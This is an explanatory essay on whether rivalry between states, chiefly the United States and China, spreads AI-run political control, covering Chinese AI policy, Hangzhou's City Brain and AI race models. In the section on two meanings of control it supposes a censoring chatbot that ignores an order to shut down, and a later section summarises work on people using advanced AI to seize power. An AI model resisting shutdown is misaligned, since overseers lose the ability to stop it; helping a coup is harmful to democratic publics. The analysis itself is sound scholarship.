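# Authoritarian states, AI and state competition: the argument over control and power

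## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) gives governments new ways to watch and manage the people they rule and to compete with other governments. One argument is that rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, will push governments to adopt AI both at home and against each other, and that AI-run systems of control will spread as a result. Critics dispute almost every part of this argument. Much of the evidence comes from China, an authoritarian state with AI companies near the technical frontier and an extensive record of published AI policy.

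The argument has five premises, though the third and the fifth are really inferences from those before them:

1. AI can increase both political control (a ruler's ability to keep opponents, officials, firms and information from threatening the regime) and state power (a state's economic and military strength relative to its rivals).
2. States compete, and those that grow weaker than their rivals lose security.
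3. So each state adopts AI for both purposes, whatever the risks.
4. Authoritarian states meet fewer obstacles at home when they do so.
5. So competition spreads AI-run control.

People who hold that rivalry forces every state to adopt AI accept premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. They do not need premise 4, because the pressure they describe, a security dilemma in which one state's precautions make its neighbours less safe, also affects democracies. Those who think AI favours authoritarian states, as an early version of the view in Nicholas Wright's 2018 essay does, rely most on premise 4 and deny only that premise 5 is inevitable, since democracies might keep the lead. Those who think political control holds authoritarian states back deny that the two gains in premise 1 usually come together. They also reverse premise 4, arguing that a ruler who silences critics loses the information and innovation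 on which state power depends. Those who think the AI race (each side speeding up for fear that the other will gain an advantage) is overstated deny premise 3, and suspect that the people who announce the competition in premise 2 partly create it.

### The premises one at a time

Premise 1 is only that AI can do both things, but China's leaders seem to expect that it will. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research institute in Washington, describes two aims in Chinese policy on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The first is to achieve frontier breakthroughs that give the state secure command of the technology. The second is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, which is meant to sustain the party's legitimacy and bring commercial returns. Beijing treats the two aims as reinforcing each other. But this policy is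 evidence of what China's leaders hope for, and rulers act on their hopes, so it supports premise 3 better than premise 1.

Premise 2 is about relative power, so if AI made every country ten percent stronger, no country would gain state power. In *National Power After AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against picturing a broad race won by whichever state adopts AI fastest and most heavily. That picture leaves out accidents, costs and new vulnerabilities, which could leave a state that hurries into AI weaker. It also assumes that the sources of power will stay the same, when AI could change them as much as industrialisation did by making factories central to national strength. But CSET also suggests that algorithms that need a lot of data may favour states that already surveil and catalogue their populations.

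The argument's strongest claim is "whatever the risks", in premise 3. It follows from premises 1 and 2 only if falling behind always harms a state more than adopting AI badly would, and if rivals cannot agree to hold back. Chinese policy already includes at least one exception. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, describes guidelines in which the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, asks authorities to weigh the scale, intensity and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries. It also encourages firms to set an "unemployment buffer period" when adopting AI on a large scale. These guidelines make more sense if the government also fears laid-off workers, because fear of foreign rivals alone would give it little reason to slow its own factories.

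Premise 4 depends on what counts as authoritarian. An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power through free elections and face no independent courts or press. Those elections, courts and press are the "obstacles" in the premise. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) instead study authoritarianism as a set of practices that any regime can adopt. They traced six AI systems from first idea to current use: number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and one system each in the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found the same conditions enabling abuse in democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures, although they had expected these conditions to vary greatly by regime. Police drew on centralised administrative data, regulation had gaps, users complied so weakly with safeguards that human oversight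 meant little, and the systems encoded traits that identify vulnerable groups.

The six cases were chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English. They can show that democracies have these weaknesses, but not that democracies have them as often as authoritarian states do, or that a democratic government gets away with exploiting them as easily. Premise 4 therefore still holds as a claim about degree.

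On premise 5, the tools of control are certainly spreading to other countries. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a 2025 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, lists how poorer governments get Chinese surveillance equipment: free trials, subsidised prices, state loans and, for Ecuador, payment in oil. Sceptics have argued that most regimes could not afford it, and Weber answers that Zimbabwe and Uganda found the money. Sceptics have also argued that the equipment achieves little without China's network of police and informers. Weber replies that other autocracies have had denser networks, comparing about one uniformed officer per 700 people in China a decade ago with one secret police officer per 166 in East Germany. The comparison gives this reply little support, because it matches uniformed police with secret police and leaves out China's informers.

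Sale is a different mechanism from the one in premise 5. A president who buys cameras to survive future protests is responding to his own citizens, and would want them even if his country had no foreign rivals. Rivalry plays a part on the seller's side, where Weber thinks Beijing gains influence by propping up friendly autocrats.

### Control of people and control of machines

The word "control" has two meanings in writing about AI, and Chinese policy closely links them. Political control is control over people and institutions. Human control of AI is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, and writers on AI safety call the failure of this ability "loss of control". A chatbot that refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen killings serves political control, but it might still ignore an order to shut down. A model that obeys its user perfectly might help that user write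 a leaflet against the government.

Since 2017 Chinese policy has required AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) read the phrase as a demand for regime security in *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. The content of the rules supports their reading. One national standard tells providers of generative AI to exclude any source of training data in which "illegal or undesirable information" exceeds 5 percent. Providers must also test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The underlying regulations forbid output that incites subversion of state power or harms the national image. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship platforms to smaller companies, which makes compliance cheaper.

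Newer Chinese documents fit that reading less well. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, has written most of the country's binding AI rules. According to Sheehan's mid-2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC spent most of the past five years on the political risks of model outputs. Over roughly the last two years, it and its subordinate bodies have also taken up psychological harm, cyber attacks and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Two of those bodies published a risk framework in 2025 that gives significant space to loss of human control. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, China's guidelines on agents require that users keep the final decision and can see what the agent does. So the same regulator now pursues both kinds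 of control, and a Chinese official who speaks of "AI safety" may mean either one.

### An everyday case: Hangzhou's City Brain

AI-driven optimisation of society means using AI to monitor people and resources and to adjust policing, services, prices or plans towards goals that the government sets. Traffic control in Hangzhou, in eastern China, is a clear example. Street cameras send footage of traffic to City Brain, a platform from Alibaba's cloud business. The software detects where traffic is building up, changes the lights, and uses the next footage to check whether the change helped. Shen's *Alibaba's City Brain project wants to help governments manage cities in China*, an undated article from an outlet that disclosed Alibaba as its owner, gives early figures on the platform's use. Six local governments had adopted it, and by Alibaba's count it ran 24 traffic lights in central Hangzhou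 and 104 in the Xiaoshan district. Cities also used it to respond to road incidents.

Shen reported in *Alibaba's cloud system helps Chinese police watch the roads with surveillance cameras* that Hangzhou police also monitor traffic through City Brain, with the help of facial recognition. A camera that counts cars for the traffic lights can thus also help find a driver, and whoever sets the system's goal chooses between those uses. Officials could change the goal from shorter journeys to early warning of crowds and keep most of the equipment in place. Weber worries that such "city brains" will let authorities stop protests before they begin. Liyanage (2025) goes further and sees in Chinese AI a quest for "precision authoritarianism" that China can export worldwide. Retimed traffic lights are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but facial recognition on the same platform makes it hard to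 dismiss.

City Brain began as a local project, and the idea has since become part of national policy. The State Council's 2025 AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through industry, services and government. CSET's translation lists governance among the programme's six key fields, which also include industry, consumption and people's livelihoods.

### When control and power part ways

Premise 1 requires only a single measure that raises both political control and state power. The conclusion requires much more, because if control and power often conflict, rulers have to choose between them. The control-power trade-off is the claim that they do conflict, so that securing a regime at home can weaken the state abroad, and strengthening the state abroad can make the regime less secure at home. A history of Chinese AI policy since 2017 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, includes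 an example of each combination of effects on control and power, although it does not classify them this way.

| | State power rises | State power falls |
|---|---|---|
| Political control rises | Facial recognition from 2017: the government gained surveillance, and Chinese firms came to dominate the world market | Crackdown on technology companies, 2020–22: the party gained a hold over firms such as Alibaba and Didi, at a cost to a leading industry |
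| Political control falls | Generative AI rules of July 2023: regulators softened a very strict draft so that Chinese developers could catch up | Last months of the zero-COVID lockdowns, 2022: the economy slowed sharply and people protested in public |

Only the facial recognition case clearly fits its cell. Chinese leaders expected the crackdown to do little damage, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021 while it was under way. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones, but nobody knows how much of that gap the crackdown caused. Beijing probably gave up little control in 2023, because the final rules remained burdensome and a chatbot that gives one user a forbidden answer threatens the party less than a post that millions share. The lockdowns were not an AI measure, and they moved from one cell to another, beginning as a show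 of control and ending in the largest open discontent for years.

The table also shows where the argument is weakest. Foreign competition rewards every measure in the left-hand column, because they all raise state power, but those in the lower half of the column reduce political control. Rivalry with the United States helped push China into that lower cell in 2023. Competition will spread AI-run control only if most measures that raise state power are like facial recognition rather than the 2023 rules.

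### Who decides on AI in China

"China" is shorthand for several bodies that share decisions about adopting or restraining AI. Real political power lies with the Communist Party, whose commissions set the direction. Ding Xuexiang, a member of its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, heads the commission for science and technology, as the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* reported. He is also a vice premier, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) gives him both titles. The State Council issues the big plans, including the national AI plan of 2017 and AI Plus. The CAC writes and enforces the rules, and also serves as the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, the chief of staff of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In an earlier study (2023), the Carnegie Endowment called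 the CAC the clear leader among regulators but doubted that its lead would last once regulation moved beyond online content. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries, without announcing it. Many policies are issued jointly. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), from the industry ministry (MIIT), lists eight issuing bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC. Local governments subsidise companies and test policies, and according to the Jamestown Foundation they experimented for almost a decade before AI Plus became central policy. Private firms build the systems and lobby over the rules, as Baidu did in 2023. The state has influence over these firms, partly through "golden shares", small stakes in companies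 such as ByteDance and Weibo that the Asia Society notes belong to a fund under the CAC. Sheehan, whose map of the bureaucracy is the fullest of these accounts, calls parts of it informed speculation, because outsiders see little of how these bodies compete for authority.

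## The view that rivalry forces every state to adopt AI

On the structural view, which commission or ministry decides in Beijing makes little difference. China and the United States would face each other whoever governed them, so both would adopt AI. The view is "structural" because it attributes adoption to the relations between states rather than to their leaders or constitutions.

### The security dilemma

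In *AI Governance*, a 2022 overview, the political scientist Allan Dafoe starts from what scholars of international relations call anarchy. No authority above the great powers makes and enforces laws, so each ultimately relies on its own force.

Suppose one such state fears attack and builds an AI system that finds flaws in its rival's software, intending to use it only in retaliation. The rival can see that the system could shut down its power grid, but it cannot see that intention, and the first state's next leader might not share it. So the rival builds a similar system, and perhaps hands part of its defence to software that reacts faster than people can. The first state now has a more dangerous neighbour, takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and speeds up. Neither government wanted a war, but both have spent money and taken risks that made them less safe.

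Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article gave the security dilemma its standard form, argued that the dilemma is mild if defending is easier than attacking and if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. AI does not meet the second condition well, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. Dafoe expects dangerous uses to be harder to separate from beneficial ones in AI than in nuclear technology, and cyber weapons to be harder to verify than nuclear tests. He adds that if experts disagree about what makes AI safe, each side can believe that its own work is careful and the other's reckless, and take more risks in response.

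Dafoe uses a standard game, the war of attrition, to estimate how much risk rational leaders would accept. In this game, two players keep raising the danger until one gives way. Under the usual assumptions, each player sacrifices on average a third of the prize's value. If a leader thinks that winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as the present improves on nuclear war, then by this reasoning the leader should be willing to race up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. Dafoe thinks that real leaders could do worse, because they may be overconfident, see backing down as dishonourable, or misunderstand the game they are in. But the figure depends on the assumed value of the prize, and nobody knows whether a lead in AI is worth close to that much. Some critics hold that racing defeats its own purpose.

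The security dilemma also explains only part of what the structural view claims. Fear of attack can account for AI in armies and cyber units but hardly for AI in policing or welfare offices, since cameras in Hangzhou do not threaten the United States. The structural view needs a second argument for those uses.

### The selection argument

Dafoe calls this second argument military-economic adaptationism. States use different technologies and institutions, some of which make a state richer or stronger. A state that refuses these falls behind the states that adopt them, until it either copies those states or comes under their influence. This can happen even if no one wants it. Dafoe accepts that people shape technologies in particular places and over short periods, but expects the effects of competition to appear mainly at larger scales.

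Selection of this kind requires competition strong enough that a state loses something it cares about by falling behind. The technology must also give an advantage that outweighs its accidents and expense, and governments must be able to see the results, or they will copy whatever is fashionable. This last condition matters more than it used to, because conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945 and selection now depends mostly on states copying one another. AI in factories probably meets it, since output is easy to compare. AI surveillance meets it poorly, because a regime that buys cameras and survives cannot easily tell whether the cameras were the reason.

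The best test of the argument comes from older technologies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured competition by how widely power was distributed among states, using each state's share of the world's population, industry, energy use and military strength. They argue that when a few states hold most of the power, conflicts are rarer and the other states have less reason to try to catch up.

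Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. With concentration one standard deviation below its mean, the use of new technologies per head grew by about 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption. Milner and Solstad also describe leaders who gave foreign rivalry as their reason for adopting technology. Stalin said in 1931 that his country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Swedish policymakers backed their country's first railways partly because they saw growing competition between states.

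These results support the claim that rivalry pushes states to adopt technology, but they do not show that it forces them to. The main regression explains only about 9 percent of the variation across countries, technologies and years. Concentration also changes slowly and has only one value worldwide each year, so the study's 82,567 observations amount to far fewer independent tests.

The theory also fits the present rivalry poorly. If power is gathering in two countries, Milner and Solstad's reasoning implies less pressure on other countries to adopt new technology, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop nuclear technology from spreading. They also found that countries adopted technology slightly faster as they became more democratic, which counts against the idea that authoritarian states face fewer obstacles, at least for railways and telephones.

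Dafoe's idea of value erosion extends the argument about selection to AI-run control. Competitors in a high-stakes contest come under pressure to give up anything people value that gets in the way of winning. Safety is the usual example, but the same pressure could erode privacy and equality. Democracies face this pressure too. In talking points prepared for a congressional hearing, Mark Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by warning that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

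The obvious objection is that two centuries of fierce competition have coincided with a great increase in freedom and welfare. Dafoe thinks this may have happened because educated and free workers were productive in industrial economies, so a state that wanted power needed their support. If AI replaces more human labour than it assists, and governments need their citizens less, competition could stop favouring freedom. This argument coherently explains how rivalry could lead to political control, but it depends on labour becoming less valuable, which may not happen. It also gives no reason to expect control to spread while states still need willing and educated workers.

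### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of cutting corners to win. Several teams, which can be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

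The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, because no other team's AI is used. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is enmity. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

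μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, and a team gains little by neglecting safety. If μ is close to zero, risk-taking decides the race, and every team drops all its precautions.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams are then in the same position, choose the same s, and each win with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

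- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, se/μ, equals the loss, 1/n. This gives s = μ/(ne), capped at 1 because that is complete safety.

With μ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, the safety level s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Starting from complete safety, a team that cuts s by one percentage point gains about 0.01 in expected payoff and loses about 0.005, so it cuts. Once both teams reach 0.5, the gain and loss from cutting another point are both 0.005, so they stop. Each team then has an expected payoff of 0.25. Each would have had 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety, but neither could trust the other to stay there.

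With five teams, s falls to 0.2. An extra rival doesn't change what a team gains by cutting safety, but it makes each team less likely to win, so each team's own recklessness is less likely to affect the outcome. With two teams and enmity lowered to 0.5, s rises to 1. Each team would still prefer to win, but losing to a rival whose AI works no longer seems bad enough to justify any risk. The danger therefore comes from hostility as much as from competition, and a fall in hostility can remove it without any team leaving the race.

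### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. In the second, the leading team looks at its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and chooses s = Δ/e, so a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

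| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', a result the paper describes as surprising. This is troubling for anyone who hopes that openness will make a race safer. But the table also shows that once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can lower the risk if enmity is moderate.

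Later work further weakens the case for secrecy. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that rush to deploy a dangerous military technology. The races in their model vary in decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are level. Whether two governments should reveal their AI capabilities to each other therefore depends on how close those capabilities are, which they cannot know beforehand.

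### Models in which states hold back

The original game is also static, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each team chooses its level of safety once, and then the race ends. Real competitors can wait, watch and change course, and the outcomes of models that allow this often include restraint.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state that is behind in a technology race would deploy the technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. The state does so while still behind only if it is highly capable and the rivals are bitterly hostile. Otherwise it holds off unless it catches up with the leader. Some people would describe China as that capable and hostile and others would not, so the model's implications depend on how hostile Beijing and Washington really are, not just on the structure of the race.

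A more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once AI capabilities get ahead of it, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if capabilities are only slightly past the safe point and race if they are far past it. This is probably because the model assumes that risk grows more and more slowly as the gap widens, so going faster adds little danger when the gap is already large. A pause would then be easiest to reach early, when the danger is also hardest to demonstrate. But the model describes profit-seeking firms, and a government that fears conquest might not pause when they would.

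States might also escape this pressure by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, so no world government has to police it, but when the rewards of coming first are high, it works only for some sizes of technological gap between the two states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work.

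Other models still end in a race, often because of how they define the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so neither invests enough in safety. But the payoff does not include safety, so a state that cared only about this payoff would neglect safety even if it had no rival, because precautions slow its own growth. The paper justifies the payoff on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one, but that is a claim about how leaders think and does not follow from the mathematics.

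Who suffers from an accident matters just as much. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a method from evolutionary biology to model a race in which only the player that ignores safety loses its gains. Selection can then work against recklessness, because careless players fail and others stop copying them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster hits everyone, so no careful survivor is left to copy. A state whose faulty AI wrecks its own benefits system will therefore serve as a warning to others, but competition cannot correct for an accident that ruins everyone.

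### Rulers who do not put winning first

None of these race models includes domestic politics. They treat each state as a single player that wants to win and to avoid disaster, so they cannot be used to predict when a ruler would put keeping political control ahead of winning. Some rulers do, for example by weakening their own armies to prevent coups even with enemies across the border.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much rulers' domestic fears matter. Suppose that two rival rulers fear that a successful AI would strengthen generals or companies able to remove them, so each values his own success at 0.5 instead of 1. If enmity is 1, both still choose a safety level of s = 0.5. Losing to the other is as bad as disaster, so success is worth the same gamble even at half the value. If enmity is 0.75, rulers without this fear would choose a safety level of about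 0.67, but rulers with it choose complete safety because they value victory only a little more than defeat. Domestic politics can therefore be left out of the structural argument only when rulers regard losing the race as a catastrophe.

The structural reply is that foreign pressure also weakens some of the domestic opposition to new technology. Milner and Solstad's model includes firms that oppose a new technology because it would displace them, consumers who want it, and a government that draws support from both. All three would suffer if the country lost a dispute with a foreign power. As competition gets stronger, the government gains more from adopting the technology, and the firms have less reason to resist it.

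This only partly answers the objection. A firm that loses its market is in a different position from a ruler who loses office and perhaps his life, and in Milner and Solstad's model the technology itself poses no danger to the government. Even without that danger, the government always settles somewhere between blocking the technology and fully supporting it. More competition increases its support but never makes it complete. The Chinese guidelines for firms on softening AI's effect on jobs look like this kind of compromise. Premise 3, that states adopt AI "whatever the risks", is a much stronger claim.

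Defenders of the structural view can also argue that a ruler who sacrifices state power for political control weakens his country, so that eventually he or a successor has to reform or give way. That may well be true over a century. But a decline that takes forty years does not frighten a ruler who expects to govern for ten, and people with similarly short horizons will decide how to use AI.

### Weapons that states declined

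States have often gone without weapons that looked useful. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Dafoe attributes partly to a taboo. China kept its arsenal below 300 warheads for decades. Sweden, which had built railways under competitive pressure, gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made.

The structural view can explain most of these cases. Dafoe points out that more warheads add little once a state can destroy any attacker in return, so China gave up almost nothing by stopping early. China has since enlarged its arsenal as its rivals' capabilities have improved, which is consistent with the structural view. Sweden could probably count on American help in a war with the Soviet Union, and South Africa's enemies were disappearing as the Cold War ended. In each case either competition or the advantage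 was weaker than it seemed, so the conditions for selection did not hold.

Each of these explanations is plausible, but if every refusal shows that a weapon was not useful enough, no refusal could count against the theory. To avoid this problem, its defenders have to say in advance which technologies states cannot refuse, and Dafoe does so for AI. He expects it to have a "persistently steep strategic gradient", meaning that each improvement brings a further advantage, with no point at which a state has enough. AI's civilian value also far exceeds that of nuclear technology, and the knowledge is much more widespread. If two AI powers stopped improving their systems because they judged that they had enough, that would count against his prediction.

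AI also has many uses beyond weapons. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) compares it with electricity and criticizes the main theories of military innovation for dealing with much narrower technologies. A country could remain rich and well defended without the atomic bomb, but not without electricity. This comparison is the best reason to think that states will find AI hard to refuse, but it doesn't show which uses they will have to adopt, since every industrial country adopted electricity and they used it in very different ways. A government that has to allow AI in its factories and laboratories can still decide against predictive policing or a particular autonomous weapon, unless that use also brings an advantage that its rivals can see.

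## The view that AI favours authoritarian states, so democracies must keep the lead

One influential, mostly American school of thought expects authoritarian governments to gain the most from adopting uses of AI that other governments decline. Its proponents argue that AI helps authoritarian states more than it helps democracies, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead in AI. Nicholas Wright, who argued early for the first claim, proposed a remedy other than staying ahead, even though the second claim seems to follow from the first.

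### Getting rich without letting go

For decades most political theorists thought that governments had to free their people to make them rich. Some repressive states grew quickly for a time, but they tended to stagnate in the long run. Wright (2018), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order*, argued that AI gives large, advanced economies a plausible way to make their citizens rich and still control them.

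The method Wright describes resembles the targeting used by online shops such as Amazon, which guesses what customers will buy from what they did on its own site. A government could guess more accurately who is likely to cause trouble, because no law would stop it from combining data from all of a person's devices. Such a system would pick out the likely author of a leaflet before it was printed, whereas censors used to remove it afterwards. Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) reported that Wright calls the result "digital authoritarianism".

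Surveillance might explain how such a state keeps order, but not why its economy keeps growing. The old rule also had exceptions long before AI. Singapore became rich under one dominant party, and the Gulf monarchies became rich on oil.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a reason to expect growth as well. "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", his 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, treated political systems as ways of processing information. Democracies spread the work among many people and firms, while dictatorships send information to the centre and decide there. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process it all fast enough, which is partly why the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Machine learning can handle enormous amounts of data in one place and usually works better with more, so concentrated information, once the main handicap of dictatorships,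 could become their decisive advantage. For example, a government that made all its citizens hand over their DNA and medical records would have a great advantage in genetic research over a country that kept those records private.

Harari assumes that the central government lacked processing capacity rather than honest reports. If officials lie to their superiors, a faster computer will still be working from false information. Even with honest reports, AI might not be able to plan an economy. Harari later added, in his 2024 book *Nexus*, that a dictator who relies on an algorithm may end up controlled by it.

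Centralised data has also not given China an obvious advantage in building the most capable AI. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that American and Chinese companies train their models on largely the same internet text, and only about 1.1 percent of it is in Chinese. Progress also increasingly depends on post-training, in which developers refine a model with specialised tasks and feedback. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and will take 55 percent by late 2026. Footage from street cameras is of little use for post-training. Surveillance data probably helps a state to recognise faces and predict dissent, as Wright feared, without helping it to build the best general models.

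### Repression without willing people

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His argument is simpler than Harari's and does not depend on growth. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he observes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocrat with powerful AI would no longer face those limits.

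Historical cases support the idea that such limits exist, but rulers have sometimes got round them. In October 1989 security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a crowd of about 70,000 people, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The party removed him, and other units opened fire.

Amodei lists four tools that worry him. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance software could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI companion could draw on years of contact with its user to shape that person's opinions. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use the other three. Only the drones would replace soldiers, and Amodei accepts that drone warfare is not yet fully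 autonomous. Surveillance software replaces informers and analysts, and governments already use it, though its effect on how long they stay in power is hard to measure.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) also argues that AI could free rulers from dependence on human enforcers. It cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. But China built that system while recruiting tens of thousands of extra police, so the technology there has supplemented human enforcers more than it has replaced them.

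Even if Amodei is right about the future, his argument differs from Wright's and Harari's. It shows that AI could make authoritarian rule harder to overthrow, not that AI makes authoritarian states stronger than democracies, since a regime could become permanent while remaining poor.

Democracies face this danger too. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials who will go along with it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It argues that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and concludes that they could succeed even in established democracies.

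### State money in China and the Emirates

Another supposed advantage is that authoritarian governments can direct money to AI without waiting for investors or voters. According to Anthropic's paper, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The other prominent case is the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies with about ten million people. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, opened an AI university, paid for its own Falcon models and invested its oil wealth in AI companies. In 2025 it announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Few democracies with such small populations have tried anything similar.

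However, the Emirates depend on American chips and need American permission to buy them. Amodei ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres well below China as a threat, because they do not develop frontier models. Their governments could still seize the data centres and use the AI inside them.

China's experience also gives little support to the idea that state money beats private money. Anthropic's paper notes that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before American export controls and still left the country far behind. According to an analysis the paper cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The paper also credits American AI companies with "a colossal capital advantage". State money has still helped both countries take part in AI.

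### Why a lead does not follow

Even if AI helps authoritarian states more than democracies, the case for a democratic lead still requires showing that a Chinese lead would seriously harm people outside China, that a democratic lead would prevent this harm, and that the effort to stay ahead would not cause something worse.

Wright instead recommended laws to limit what governments and technology giants can do at home, protection for privacy and a varied press, and foreign aid to influence how other countries use the technology. In a talk that NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018) summarises, he also urged the United States to lead by example and keep helping to set internet standards. He saw a contest between two models of society, in which a country can do well without having the best AI.

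A lead would also do little for people who already live under authoritarian rule, because police do not need the world's best model to identify a protester. Amodei admits that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the "default outcome" within China, and that several evenly matched powers could each repress their own people. In the better of the two futures in Anthropic's paper, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. That lead would postpone some kinds of automated repression by a year or two. To prevent them, democracies would have to use the time to make Beijing change course, and the paper says little about how they would do that beyond gaining "leverage".

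### From Schmidt to Amodei

The policy has changed considerably since 2021, mainly because its advocates came to expect much more powerful AI. That year, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned Congress that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In its final report, the commission asked for an "AI-ready" military by 2025, 32 billion dollars a year for non-defence AI research by 2026, and a lead of at least two generations in chips. It was mostly concerned with ordinary economic and military competition.

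In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI plausible by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon afterwards, because AI would take over AI research. He thought a country one or two years ahead at that point might have a decisive military advantage. He also argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time making its AI safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. Later versions of the argument also give this reason for keeping the lead.

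In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and a share in the benefits of AI as an incentive, until even its rivals preferred to join. By January 2026 he was writing more about the threat, and he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In its May paper, Anthropic put the lead at 12 to 24 months by 2028. It urged the United States to tighten chip controls, export American AI and stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

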